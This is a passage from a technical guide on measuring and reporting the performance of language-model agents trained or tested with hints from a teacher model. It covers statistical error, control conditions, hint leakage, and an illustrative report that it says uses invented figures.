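Giving the agent the answer shows whether it can use even the most direct help. If it succeeds only 70% of the time with the answer in view, it may need something other than a better hint. However, the success rate with the answer is not always an upper limit on the success rate with hints. In a household task, the answer is a list of actions, which can fail if the agent follows it from the wrong starting point. GPT-4's comments with the solution failed this way in MINT.

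With 400 tasks, a 19-point difference between two conditions is clear, but a 4-point difference could be chance. If the conditions give different results on a share $q$ of $n$ tasks, the standard error of the difference in their success rates is about $\sqrt{q/n}$, which is 2.5 points for $q = 0.25$ and $n = 400$.

This experiment measures only success with hints. To measure the other two quantities, the builder would train a separate copy of the agent under each condition, then test every copy without help on both old and new tasks. The control without a teacher also matters here, because training with hints can take several times as long as plain GRPO. The fixed message is worth testing too, because in *SocraticPO* the student did worse with it than with no second attempt.

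In the training version of the test, the copy of the agent trained with answers in view shows the effect of giving too much away, rather than an upper limit on how much hints can help. It should do very well with help and badly alone. If the copy trained with real hints shows the same pattern, the hints probably gave too much away.

### Reporting a score earned with help

A score earned with hints reflects both the agent and the teacher, so it should appear beside the agent's score without hints. For example, *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a collection of puzzles written by people, gives models any hints that the puzzle's author posted when measuring its main scores, but it also tests two models without them. On the 40 puzzles that had hints, removing them lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's score by 10.5 points and Claude Opus 5.5's by 15.0. Nearly all the loss came from puzzles with two or more hints.

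The other 215 puzzles had the same prompts in both runs, so they show the variation due to chance. Overall accuracy on them changed by at most 1.4 points, but 9 to 13 puzzles went from right to wrong and a similar number from wrong to right. At that rate, chance would typically move the score on 40 puzzles by about 5 points. The loss for Opus is fairly convincing, but the loss for Sol is only about twice what chance would typically produce.

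A report on the invoice agent should also name the teacher, state what information it had and how often it could give hints, and include the leak rate. With invented figures, it might read: "The agent solved 62% of 400 tasks with one hint per attempt from a teacher that had the answer, and 40% alone with the same amount of computation. The guessing test found leaks in 3% of hints. After training on hinted attempts, the agent working without help solved 55% of the same tasks and 46% of new ones. After equally long training without a teacher, it solved 48% and 45%." A reader could see from the last two sentences that the hints mostly helped with tasks the agent had already seen.
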